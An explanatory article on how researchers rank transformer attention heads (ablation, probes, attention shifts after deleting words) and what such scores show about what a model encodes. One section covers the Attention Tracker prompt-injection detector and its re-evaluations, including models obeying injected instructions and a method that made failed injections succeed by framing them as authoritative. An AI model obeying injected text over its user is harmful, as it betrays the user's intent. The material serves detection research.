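# Measuring the relevance of attention heads in transformers, and what the measures show about what a model encodes

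## What an attention head does, and what "relevant" and "encodes" can mean

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of inputs, usually pieces of text, and computes a prediction from it. Almost every large language model is a transformer. Its attention heads are the parts that move information from one place in the text to another. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 144 heads, all of which Huang (2026) tested in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* Newer models of modest size have more. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives 272 for Gemma-3-4B, 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1,152 for Qwen3-4B.

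Studying so many heads one at a time is slow, so researchers usually begin with a relevance score, which is any number that ranks heads by their connection to a task or concept. A head may score high because it puts weight on a certain word, because the model fails without it, or because a classifier can predict some fact from its output. These findings are quite different, but a paper may report any of them by saying that the head "encodes" the concept.

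### From tokens to predictions

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a feed-forward block that works on each position separately. Every head and every MLP adds its own vector to the one at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a "communication channel", since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. At each position it has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A vector added by one component stays in the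 stream unless a later component adds the opposite.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one number (a logit) for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token. A researcher can therefore calculate how much any head contributed directly.

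### One head, with numbers

In a model that produces text from left to right, a head at position *i* can draw on that position and the earlier ones. It multiplies the residual stream at *i* by a weight matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the stream at each available position *j* by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key (multiply matching coordinates, then add) gives a score for each *j*. The head divides the scores by the square root of $d_h$, the number of coordinates in the query, and applies softmax:

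$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

These weights sum to one and make up the head's attention distribution at position *i*. To say that a head "attends to" a token means that the weight on it is large, and nothing more. The head's output is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\; x_j W_V W_O$$

$W_V$ compresses each vector to the head's size, often 64 or 128 coordinates, and $W_O$ expands the result to the full width of the residual stream. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the query-key part of the head, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the output-value part.

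In an invented example, a model has to predict the next word after "Anna has lost", and one of its attention heads has the query (1, 1, 1, 1) at the position of "lost". The keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "Anna", (1, −1, 1, −1) for "has" and (1, 1, 1, −1) for "lost". Queries and keys have four coordinates, so the head divides their dot products by √4 = 2. Two coordinates of the residual stream, which is far wider in a real model, are enough to show what the head writes.

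| | Anna | has | lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key dot product | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Score, after dividing by 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Exponential of the score | 7.39 | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| Attention weight | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| Vector from the output-value part | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Weight times vector | (2.00, 0) | (0, 0.09) | (0, 0.49) |

The last row adds up to (2.00, 0.58), which is the vector the head writes. If the residual stream at "lost" held (0.50, 1.00) before, it now holds (2.50, 1.58).

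Suppose the first coordinate is positive for a feminine subject and negative for a masculine one, and the unembedding adds it to the logit of "her" and subtracts it from the logit of "his". Then the head directly raises the logit of "her" by 2 and lowers the logit of "his" by 2. Ignoring the normalisation steps that rescale the stream between components, this multiplies the odds of "her" against "his" by more than fifty.

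### Where it attends, what it writes, and what happens next

If the output-value part turned "Anna" into (0.03, 0) instead of (3, 0), the contribution from "Anna" would drop from 2.00 to 0.02. The attention weights would stay the same, so a picture of them would still show the head attending mostly to the subject of the sentence.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a 2018 Google model, and measured the length of each transformed vector alongside its attention weight. BERT's heads put remarkably large weights on the separator, a token that only marks where a passage ends. But the separator's vectors were short, and tended to be shorter the more weight a head gave it (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the large weights and small vectors roughly cancelled.

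In current models, the first token often plays this role, and researchers call it an attention sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that the softmax forces the weights to sum to one even when no token has useful information for a head, so the surplus goes to a token whose vector is near zero. Sok and colleagues scored the heads of three models by their average weight on the first token, then removed heads one at a time. Removing a high-scoring head barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing a low-scoring head had more varied effects and occasionally caused a clear drop in accuracy.

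So a head can have a strong, stable attention pattern even if removing it barely affects the model's performance. But the size of the effect depends on the performance measure. When Sok and colleagues used the same score to prune Llama-3.1-8B by a quarter, average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests fell only from 0.673 to 0.631, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts running text, rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

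One set of weights determines where a head attends and another determines what it writes, and this separation also affects a model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers with a single layer of heads and no MLPs. In these models, a head can attend from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep", and so raise the probability of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But what the head writes depends only on the token it attends to, "keep", and how strongly it attends to it. Whatever raises the probability of "mind" after "in" therefore also raises it after "at", which makes the model more likely to produce "keep at mind", an effect Elhage and colleagues call a bug.

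A third question is how later layers use the vector, which the head's own weights do not determine. In the example, the unembedding responded to the first coordinate. If the unembedding and every later head and MLP had ignored that coordinate, the head would have written the same (2.00, 0.58) without affecting the choice between "her" and "his". A later MLP could also cancel the head's contribution to that coordinate by adding (−2, 0). Or a later head could carry the contribution to another position, where it affects the prediction of a much later word. Measuring a head's direct contribution to the logits misses this last kind of influence, which is one reason researchers intervene on the running model.

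### Ways to intervene, and one way to read

Researchers first studied transformers mostly by mapping attention weights and treating the maps as explanations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts how this practice lost credibility, partly because Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns could yield the same predictions. Researchers now have several other tools.

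- Token ablation changes the input. The researcher deletes, masks or replaces a token and runs the model again. (Deleting a token also forces the weights on the remaining ones to rise, which complicates any comparison of attention.)
- Head ablation leaves the input alone and replaces a head's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on another input. The choice among these affects the result.
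- Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run into another, for example from "Peter has lost" into "Anna has lost", and measures how far the prediction moves.
- Attention knockout blocks a head from attending to chosen positions by setting those scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that their weights become zero.
- A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations. It changes nothing in the model.

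The attention sink shows why the first two should be kept separate. Sok and colleagues cite Barbero and colleagues (2025), who found that leaving out the first token can badly damage a model that was trained with it. Yet many of the heads that attend to this token are expendable, so a token's importance doesn't establish that a given head attending to it is important.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) notes a limit of knockout, which is that it tests where critical information propagates, not where it is located. Cutting a telephone cable stops a message from arriving, even though the cable doesn't store the message. Information can also be stored without having any effect, like a letter in a locked drawer.

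*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* simulated an old processor running video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of 1,560 stopped every game, and disabling some others stopped only one game. The transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, and none is specific to a game, so the paper calls it "grossly misleading" to conclude that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

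### Four claims inside "the head encodes X"

Saying that an attention head encodes the subject's gender in "Anna has lost" could mean that the head's weights store the gender, that the head's output for this sentence contains it, that a probe can decode it from that output, or that the model uses that information. None of these implies all the others.

To say that a head stores information is to make a claim about its weights, which doesn't depend on the input. In the simplest models, a researcher can check this claim by multiplying the output-value part by the embedding and unembedding matrices. The resulting table shows how much attending to each token would raise or lower the score of every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues note that for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has some 2.5 billion entries. Some heads in larger models also store information. Geva and colleagues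 found heads whose parameters often map a subject to one of its attributes.

But the output alone cannot establish this, because the invented head could write the same vector, (2.00, 0.58), in two ways. Its weights may turn the name "Anna" into a feminine signal, or an earlier layer may have put that signal into the residual stream at "Anna" and the head only copies it. Copying is common. By one summary statistic, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined were mainly copying heads.

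Presence needs a comparison, because a single vector isn't "about" anything until one knows what it would have been otherwise. Say that "Peter" draws the same attention as "Anna" but yields (−3, 0), so that the head writes (−2.00, 0.58). The sign of the first coordinate now varies with gender. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information for this, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

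$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. If half the sentences have a woman as subject and half have a man, the uncertainty is one bit, and knowing the sign removes all of it.

Decodability is narrower because it depends on the probe. Most researchers use linear probes, which divide the space of activations with a flat boundary. If a head writes (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for feminine subjects and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for masculine ones, its output fully determines the gender, but no straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe cannot recover it reliably. A probe can also succeed because it has learned the task itself, so probes need controls.

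Use is the strongest of the four claims, and influence is not enough to establish it. Yetman imagines someone who has a map of Toronto but can only soak up spilled milk with it. The map carries information about the streets, but that information plays no part in cleaning the floor. Similarly, when ablating a head hurts a model's accuracy, the drop may have nothing to do with the information the head carries. To show use, a researcher has to change the information itself and see the output change as expected if the model uses that information. In the example, this means patching in the head's output from "Peter has lost" and checking whether the prediction moves from "her" towards "his". Even then, the head may only carry the information, so use does not imply storage.

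Models sometimes use information that probes decode poorly, and fail to use information that probes decode well. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which handles patches of an image as tokens, to count black shapes. In the middle layers, they copied the activation of a shape from an image with two shapes into an image that contained only that shape. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count poorly from such patches. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the same kind of patch with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying the activation did not change the answer.

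This experiment used one small model and artificial images, and it intervened on positions, not heads. Still, two papers from 2026 report that language-related information can be decodable without being used. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports this for the nesting of brackets. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports it for a text's time horizon, and finds that the heads that encode this property best are almost entirely different from those that causally use it.

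Philosophers have tried to specify what makes an internal activation a "representation". Machine learning uses the word much more loosely, for any internal activation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that an activation carry information about a property, that the system use that information for its task, and that the activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Yetman keeps versions of the first two conditions but drops the third, arguing that a map that is wrong about every street except the highways is still useful to a driver who stays on the highways. Neither Harding nor Yetman would say that a head represents gender merely because removing it changes a pronoun in the model's output.

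Huang ranks the evidence in five levels, from lowest to highest: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role. In this ranking, an ablation result by itself reaches the third level, intervention effect. Storage is not a separate level because it is a question about weights, and a head could store an association that a given test never requires.

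For any relevance score, we need to ask which of the four claims it supports. A score based only on attention weights gives little support to any of them on its own, because it leaves out the lower rows of the table above. If the weights change when "Anna" is replaced with "Peter", some difference between the names has reached the queries or the keys, but the vector the head writes may hardly have changed.

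## Deleting words from the input and measuring how attention shifts

If a head helps a model choose between "her" and "his", its attention will probably change when the word that determines the gender is deleted. Several relevance scores use this idea. They take little compute, since they require only the attention weights from two runs of the model. But deleting a word changes the weights in almost every head, including heads that have nothing to do with gender, because the weights on the remaining words must still sum to one.

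### The procedure

A researcher who ranks heads this way takes five steps.

1. Choose the tokens that carry the information of interest, such as "Anna" in "Anna has lost".
2. Delete them, mask them with a neutral placeholder, or replace them with other words, such as "Peter".
3. Run the model on both versions and record each head's attention distribution, for example at the position where the model makes its prediction.
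4. Compute a distance between each head's two distributions. (A deleted token gets a weight of zero in the second.)
5. Average the distance over many inputs and rank the heads by it.

Jensen-Shannon divergence is a standard choice for the distance. It compares each of the two distributions, $p$ and $q$, with their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

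The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when two attention distributions are the same, and reaches ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms), when no token has weight in both. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) used it to compare different heads of BERT on the same text, and found that heads in the same layer often have similar attention distributions. Both distributions in that comparison cover the same tokens, unlike distributions measured before and after a deletion.

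Another option is to measure the change in entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads its attention out. Entropy does not depend on which tokens these are, so if a head moves all its attention from "Anna" to "lost", its entropy stays at zero. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) therefore cautions that low entropy does not show that the attended positions are relevant. The maximum entropy for *N* tokens is ln *N*, so deleting tokens lowers it. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) corrects for this by dividing entropy by ln *N*, and as a check computes entropy over the first 256 positions only. *Time in the Residual Stream* includes entropy shift among six head scores and finds that it agrees with the scores from probes but not with the causal scores.

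A researcher can also add up the attention weights on part of the text, such as the user's instruction, and measure how that sum changes. Attention Tracker, a method for detecting manipulated inputs, works this way.

### What deletion does by itself

Suppose a head puts weight *a* on a token. If the researcher deletes that token and no other query or key changes, the softmax denominator shrinks by a fraction *a*, so every remaining weight is multiplied by 1/(1 − *a*).

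Take a head with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and delete the first token. The new weights are (0, 0.6, 0.4). The midpoint is (0.25, 0.45, 0.3), and the two halves of the divergence are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.5\ln 2 + 0.5\ln\tfrac{2}{3}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.072 + 0.144 = 0.216 \text{ nats.}$$

This shift is about a third of the maximum, but it comes entirely from removing the deleted token's weight and rescaling the rest. The head still divides its attention between the second and third tokens in the ratio 3 to 2, as it did before the deletion. If the researcher compares only the surviving tokens and rescales their old weights to sum to one, the old and new distributions are both (0.6, 0.4), and the shift is zero.

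The same thing happens with any weights. Since the survivors keep their proportions, the way the head divides its attention among them cancels out of the divergence, which leaves a function of *a* alone:

$$\mathrm{JS}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a\ln 2 + (1-a)\ln(1-a) - (2-a)\ln\left(1-\tfrac{a}{2}\right)\right]$$

The divergence increases with $a$, the attention weight a head gave the deleted token, because its slope, $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2-a}{1-a}$, is always positive. It is 0.036 for a weight of 0.1, 0.075 for 0.2, 0.216 for 0.5 and 0.526 for 0.9. On a single input, ranking heads by their shift therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their original attention to the token, which doesn't require a second run. Averaging over many inputs can reorder a few heads, because the curve bends slightly upwards.

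Other distances have versions of this problem. The weight on any region that keeps all its tokens also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), so a head can seem to attend more to the rest of the sentence when its weights have only been renormalized. Entropy is worse, because the sign of the change depends on how attention is spread over the remaining tokens. In the example, entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.67 nats. If the other half of the attention had been spread evenly over a hundred tokens, the same deletion would have raised it by 1.61 nats.

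Ranking the surviving tokens by attention weight, and comparing their order before and after deletion, avoids the problem. Deletion alone doesn't change that order, so the rank correlation stays at 1. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* pairs entropy with a rank correlation for a similar reason, although it compares stages of training, not edited inputs.

### A large shift in attention, and no change in the output

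Deletion also changes the head's output. If *v* is the vector that the output-value part makes from the deleted token, then again with nothing else changed,

$$\text{new output} - \text{old output} = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(\text{old output} - v).$$

This follows because the new output is the old one minus *a* times *v*, all divided by 1 − *a*. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, proved the corresponding formula for the size of the change. A language model stores keys and values for all the text it has read, so engineers discard some tokens to save memory. Many methods discard the tokens with the lowest attention, and Goel and colleagues got better results by also taking the value vectors into account.

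The change is zero when *v* equals the old output. With the earlier weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), if the first coordinates of the three tokens' vectors are 4, 2 and 7, the output's first coordinate is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 4 before the first token is deleted and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4 afterwards. The attention shifts by 0.216 nats, but this coordinate of the output stays the same. If the first token's coordinate were 10 instead, the output's coordinate would fall from 7 to 4 for the same shift in attention.

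Low attention limits how much the output can change. *ForesightKV* (2026) extends the calculation to several deleted tokens and shows that if no value vector is longer than *C*, the output moves by at most 2*C* times the attention they had. High attention doesn't guarantee a large change, however. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) proves that keys, queries and attention scores alone don't determine the size of the change. Knowing the lengths of the deleted vectors isn't enough either, because vectors of the same length can point in different directions.

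Attention sinks are an extreme case. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a first token whose vector is near zero, deleting that token makes the head's output about ten times longer without changing its direction. This may be part of why leaving out the first token damages models so badly.

Measuring the change in a head's output is therefore better than measuring the change in its attention, but it still combines the loss of the deleted word's contribution with the added weight on the remaining words. For "Anna has lost", the head's output was (2.00, 0.58), where the first coordinate represents gender. Deleting "Anna" changes the output to (0, 1.73). This removes the gender signal, as it should, but it also triples the second coordinate, only because "has" and "lost" now get more weight. A researcher studying gender has to measure the change along the direction that represents gender.

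Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, do something like this for models that describe images. For each word in a description, they rank the heads by how far the word's logit would fall if the head could not attend to certain image tokens. Running the model again for every head and word would take too long, so they estimate the fall:

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j\in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar G)}{1 - \sum_{j\in R} A_j}$$

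Here $R$ is the set of blocked tokens, $A_j$ is the weight on token $j$, $G_j$ is the rate at which the logit rises with that weight, and $\bar G$ is the attention-weighted average of these rates. For a single token, the formula is the identity above with its sign reversed, measured along the direction that raises the word's logit. The denominator accounts for the renormalisation. To score a head, Wahba and colleagues include only the image tokens whose removal should lower the logit.

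For the word "sheep" in one caption, the method kept 71 of 1,024 heads. Wahba and colleagues then actually blocked the attention of the selected heads in six models, and this affected the predicted word more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria. The estimate uses a logit read off at the head's own layer, so it leaves out whatever later layers do with the head's output. But unlike the size of an attention shift, it predicts the effect of an intervention, so researchers can check it by intervening.

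### Moved positions, earlier layers and odd sentences

So far, nothing has changed except the missing token. In a real model, several other things do.

Deleting a word moves all the later words one place to the left. In "Anna has lost", a head that always attends to the preceding token attends from "lost" to "has". If the researcher deletes "has", the head attends to "Anna" instead, and the divergence is at its maximum, although the head would have done the same with any three words. Such heads are not rare. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) picked the quarter of heads in a small language model whose attention varied least between inputs. Halfway through training, they replaced these heads' attention with fixed patterns that depend only on position, and perplexity rose by just 0.77 percent.

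Li and colleagues also note that the variance of a head's attention measures how well a fixed pattern would fit it, not how important the head is. Variance depends on how concentrated the attention is, and their low-variance heads tended to have diffuse attention. When they removed heads entirely, choosing them by their estimated effect on the model's loss worked better than choosing those with low variance. This caution applies to attention shifts generally, because a head whose attention hardly moves may still compute something useful from the vectors it reads.

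To keep later tokens from changing position, a researcher can replace a word with another that has the same number of tokens, or delete it and let the remaining tokens keep their original position numbers. Liu, Tian and Wang (2026), in *ACCT*, keep the original numbers when they pass a shortened context from one model to another.

The influence of earlier layers is a harder problem. With positions held fixed, the query and key at a surviving token change only if an earlier layer had carried information there from the deleted token. The first layer has no layers before it, so its whole shift is renormalisation. In a later layer, any shift beyond renormalisation comes from what earlier heads and MLPs wrote. A head in layer 20 may shift because a head in layer 3 copied the subject's gender to the verb, and the layer 20 head's score doesn't show which head was responsible.

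To find out which tokens matter to a head, Liu and colleagues remove one token's key and value, leave every query and all the other keys and values unchanged, and renormalise the attention weights. This controls for the effects of earlier layers, but the attention shift then depends only on the head's original attention, *a*, and so adds no information. Liu and colleagues instead score the change in the head's output. This is a problem for measures based on attention shifts, because any part of the shift that *a* doesn't determine comes from earlier layers.

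An experiment can also hold attention fixed while the rest of the model's computation varies. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) runs a model once to record all its attention weights, then ablates some heads in a second run that reuses those weights. The ablation can then change the information later heads receive but not their attention weights. The results were similar to those of ordinary ablation. Reusing the recorded weights after replacing a word, rather than ablating a head, would show how much of the change in the model's prediction depends on attention shifting.

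Finally, deletion can produce sentences that rarely appear in the model's training data. "Has lost" is not a normal English sentence, and some heads may shift their attention because the sentence is ungrammatical, regardless of which word is missing. Masking the word is less of a problem for BERT, which was trained on text with masked words, but models like GPT-2 were trained without masks. The best remedy is to use pairs of natural sentences. *Time in the Residual Stream* takes a sentence such as "The platform team should patch the authentication service" and adds either "right now" or "next year", two phrases that differ in length by at most one token.

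Natural replacements also avoid renormalisation, because no token is missing. But they can prevent the score from identifying the relevant head. In the invented example, swapping "Anna" for "Peter" leaves the head's attention unchanged, so its shift score would be zero, even though that head writes the gender.

### Masking words to find heads for syntax

The best-documented use of this method on language is by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023). In *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, they looked for heads in BERT and its relative RoBERTa that track grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject. They call their method leave-one-out probing. In "Anna has lost", they would mask the verb, "lost", and, for each head, rank the other words by how much their attention distributions changed. If the subject, "Anna", was among the top three,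 the head had a hit. A head's score for the subject relation is its hit rate over many sentences.

They compared this with a simpler score that uses no masking. For each head, this score takes the three words that attend most to the verb and again counts a hit if the subject is among them.

The two scores rank the heads differently. Across five grammatical relations, their rank correlation was only 0.08 to 0.23 in BERT and −0.09 to 0.33 in RoBERTa. If masking only removed the weight on the verb, the rankings would be identical, since the words that attend most to the verb would lose the most weight. Masking a word instead of deleting it therefore has effects beyond renormalisation. A masked position can still receive attention, and the mask changes the output of earlier layers. The low agreement is also a concern because both scores are supposed to find the same heads.

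Ma and colleagues suspected that many high-ranking heads respond to words that often occur together, whether or not they are grammatically related. They tested this with two control tasks. In one, they changed a word's form to make the sentence ungrammatical, for example from "members introduced legislation" to "members introduction legislation". In the other, they left the sentence unchanged and labelled a pair of unrelated words as if they were related. A head that tracks grammar should do badly on both tasks, so they lowered the rank of heads that did well. The table gives the percentage of hits for the five top-ranked heads in BERT, averaged over the five relations.

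| Test sentences | Plain attention | Plain attention, with controls | Masking | Masking, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct relations | 54.0 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Correct relations, rare word pairs | 41.4 | 45.2 | 54.4 | 60.4 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 67.8 | 53.4 | 54.6 | 38.0 |
| Unrelated word pairs | 18.2 | 10.2 | 17.9 | 9.5 |

Without controls, the supposed grammar heads from both methods linked the two words more often in ungrammatical sentences than in correct ones. The rankings were also unstable. When Ma and colleagues split the sentences by length, number of clauses or distance between the two words, the correlation between the rankings fell as low as 0.22 without controls, compared with 0.75 to 0.96 with both controls.

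Masking did no worse when the two words rarely occur together, whereas plain attention lost more than twelve points. This is some evidence that the shifts in attention reflect more than familiar word pairs.

The control with ungrammatical sentences may be too strict, though. A reader of "members introduction legislation" can still guess who introduced what, and a head that does the same is arguably tracking the relation despite a typing error. The control with unrelated pairs does not have this weakness, and its results are less worrying, since the heads scored only about 18 percent on it even without controls. The controls only improve the choice among attention patterns. Ma and colleagues did not change any head's output, so their results show that some heads' attention correlates with grammar, but not whether BERT uses those heads to work out the grammar.

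### Attention Tracker

A more recent and more practical use of attention shifts is detecting prompt injection, in which text the model is processing tells it to do something other than what the user asked. For example, an email that a model is summarising may contain such an instruction. Prompt injection is a serious problem for AI agents because they read a lot of material from strangers. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) noticed that during these attacks some heads attend less to the user's original instruction and more to the injected one. They named this the distraction effect and used it to build a detector.

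The detector looks at one position, the last token of the prompt, and adds up each head's attention to the original instruction. To choose the heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 ordinary sentences, and made a second set by adding a simple injected instruction to each. A head qualifies if

$$(\mu_N - k\sigma_N) - (\mu_A + k\sigma_A) > 0,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its attention to the instruction, for normal (*N*) and attacked (*A*) inputs. With $k = 4$, their usual setting, the two groups have to be very far apart. A head with means of 0.60 and 0.20 and standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05 would just make it, because 0.48 is more than 0.40. For a new input, the detector averages the attention to the instruction over the chosen heads, and raises an alarm if this average, the focus score, is low.

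In Llama-3-8B, only about 0.3 percent of the heads qualify, or roughly three. Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random attack looks more suspicious than a random harmless input (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On deepset, a public set of injections, averaging over all heads of Llama-3-8B gave 0.821, while using only the selected heads gave 0.986. Across five models, the selected heads scored 0.97 to 0.99 on deepset and 0.99 to 1.00 on another set.

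Adding text has the opposite effect to deleting it. If the new text takes a share *b* of a head's attention, the weight on everything else, including the instruction, is multiplied by 1 − *b*. The attacked sentences in the selection set were all longer than the normal ones, so any addition would have caused part of the drop in attention to the instruction. To test whether length matters, Hung and colleagues gave Llama-3 the same instruction followed by more and more data. The focus score fell only slightly compared with the growth in length, so length alone is unlikely to explain the effect, at least for inputs of this kind. Adding a harmless sentence of equal length in the same place would be an even better control.

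### Two re-evaluations

Two papers from October 2026 tested the method on harder material. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, first repeated the original experiment on the same five models, after correcting a code error that had misplaced the boundary of the instruction for some models. They also found that the published code uses a different score from the one described in the original paper. The code divides the attention on the instruction by the combined attention on the instruction and the data, which leaves out attention sinks and other tokens. The method again did very well on deepset, with an average AUROC of 0.97.

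It did much worse on AgentDojo, a test in which the injected text sits inside the long, structured results that an agent's tools return. Its scores on the five models averaged 0.57, close to chance, and ranged from 0.39 to 0.83. Choosing the heads with examples from AgentDojo raised the average only to 0.62.

The reason seems to be that attention does not always move in the expected direction. In Qwen2-1.5B, the model Kawasaki and Lee examined most closely, 41.7 percent of heads attended *more* to the user's instruction under attack in AgentDojo. The selection rule discards these heads. A classifier that weights every head and allows for both directions reached 0.94 on AgentDojo, so the attention patterns did contain the information, but in different heads. The weights it learned on AgentDojo had almost nothing in common with those it learned on the other sets (cosine similarities of 0.06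 to 0.17, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 no relation). The experiment used only 51 examples from AgentDojo, and about a quarter of the heads did not keep a stable direction when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the examples, so the result for any single head is weak evidence.

Their results on a set of emails give the original claim more support. For every attack, they had a language model rewrite the email without the injected instruction, so the two versions were closely matched. The heads chosen from the 30 simple sentences scored 0.89 on these pairs. The distraction effect therefore seems to be real in short texts, and not just a result of comparing different kinds of document.

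Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested what Attention Tracker's score responds to. They gave 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format to each of two current open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, then separated the attacks that the model followed from those it didn't. Attention Tracker distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs well, with an AUROC of 0.949 for Qwen and 0.887 for Gemma. For failed attacks, the AUROC was only 0.691 for Qwen and 0.636 for Gemma.

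PIShield, a probe trained on the residual stream to detect injections, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.898 and 0.980 on failed attacks but 0.637 and 0.821 on successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore refuse, while attention shifts when the injected text is shaping the answer. The two detectors seem to measure different things, although both detect prompt injection.

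Other differences between successful and failed attacks may explain part of the gap. Gupta and Tembey made some failed attacks succeed by adding text that presents the injected instruction as authoritative, and this text may attract attention whether or not the model obeys. These attacks make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The gap was just as large on Qwen, so the added text is unlikely to be the full explanation. But Gupta and Tembey point out that successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length and source.

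### Does a good detector show what its heads encode?

A detector only has to be accurate, so the heads it uses need not affect the model's behaviour, just as a barometer can predict rain without causing it.

Of the four claims about encoding, Attention Tracker supports a version of decodability. A threshold on the average of a few attention weights is about the simplest probe possible, and on short inputs it separates attacks from harmless text almost perfectly. But it measures only where the heads attend, not what they write. If the injected tokens had short value vectors in those heads, the detector would work equally well even though the heads would add almost nothing to the residual stream. The detector gives no evidence about storage, since nobody has looked at what the weights of these heads contain.

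The AgentDojo results are also evidence against the view that the selected heads are where a model represents injections. A head that represented "this text contains a foreign instruction" should do so whether the text is a bank statement or a single sentence. A more modest interpretation is that these heads attend to whatever instruction the model is about to carry out. This would fit Gupta and Tembey's finding that the score changes more when an attack succeeds, but neither paper tested it.

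The heads' association with success does not establish that the model causally uses them. By the time a head in a middle layer attends to the injected text, earlier layers may already have led the model to treat that text as an instruction. The attention would then be a result of the model's compliance, not its cause. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) distinguishes, for machine translation, between a head attending to something, its attention being necessary for the task, and its attention benefiting the task. Average attention establishes only the first. To test the other two, one forces the attention down to 0.01 or up to 0.99 and measures performance.

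For prompt injection, a causal intervention would mean blocking the selected heads from attending to the injected text and counting how often the model goes back to following the user's instruction, then doing the same with randomly chosen heads for comparison. Gupta and Tembey list causal interventions among future work.

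## Ranking heads by attention to a gender cue in machine translation

Gupta and Tembey left open whether the heads behind Attention Tracker influence what a model does. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of influence on gender in machine translation. They ranked heads by their attention to "he" or "she", removed the top ones, and checked whether the model still chose the right gender. This ranking is simpler than one based on how attention shifts after deleting words, because it needs only the attention weights from one ordinary run. But it assumes that attention is some guide to importance, which researchers disputed in 2019.

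### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether the words that get the most attention are responsible for the prediction. Most of the models tested were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. In these models, a single attention layer on top averages the results into one vector for a classifier.

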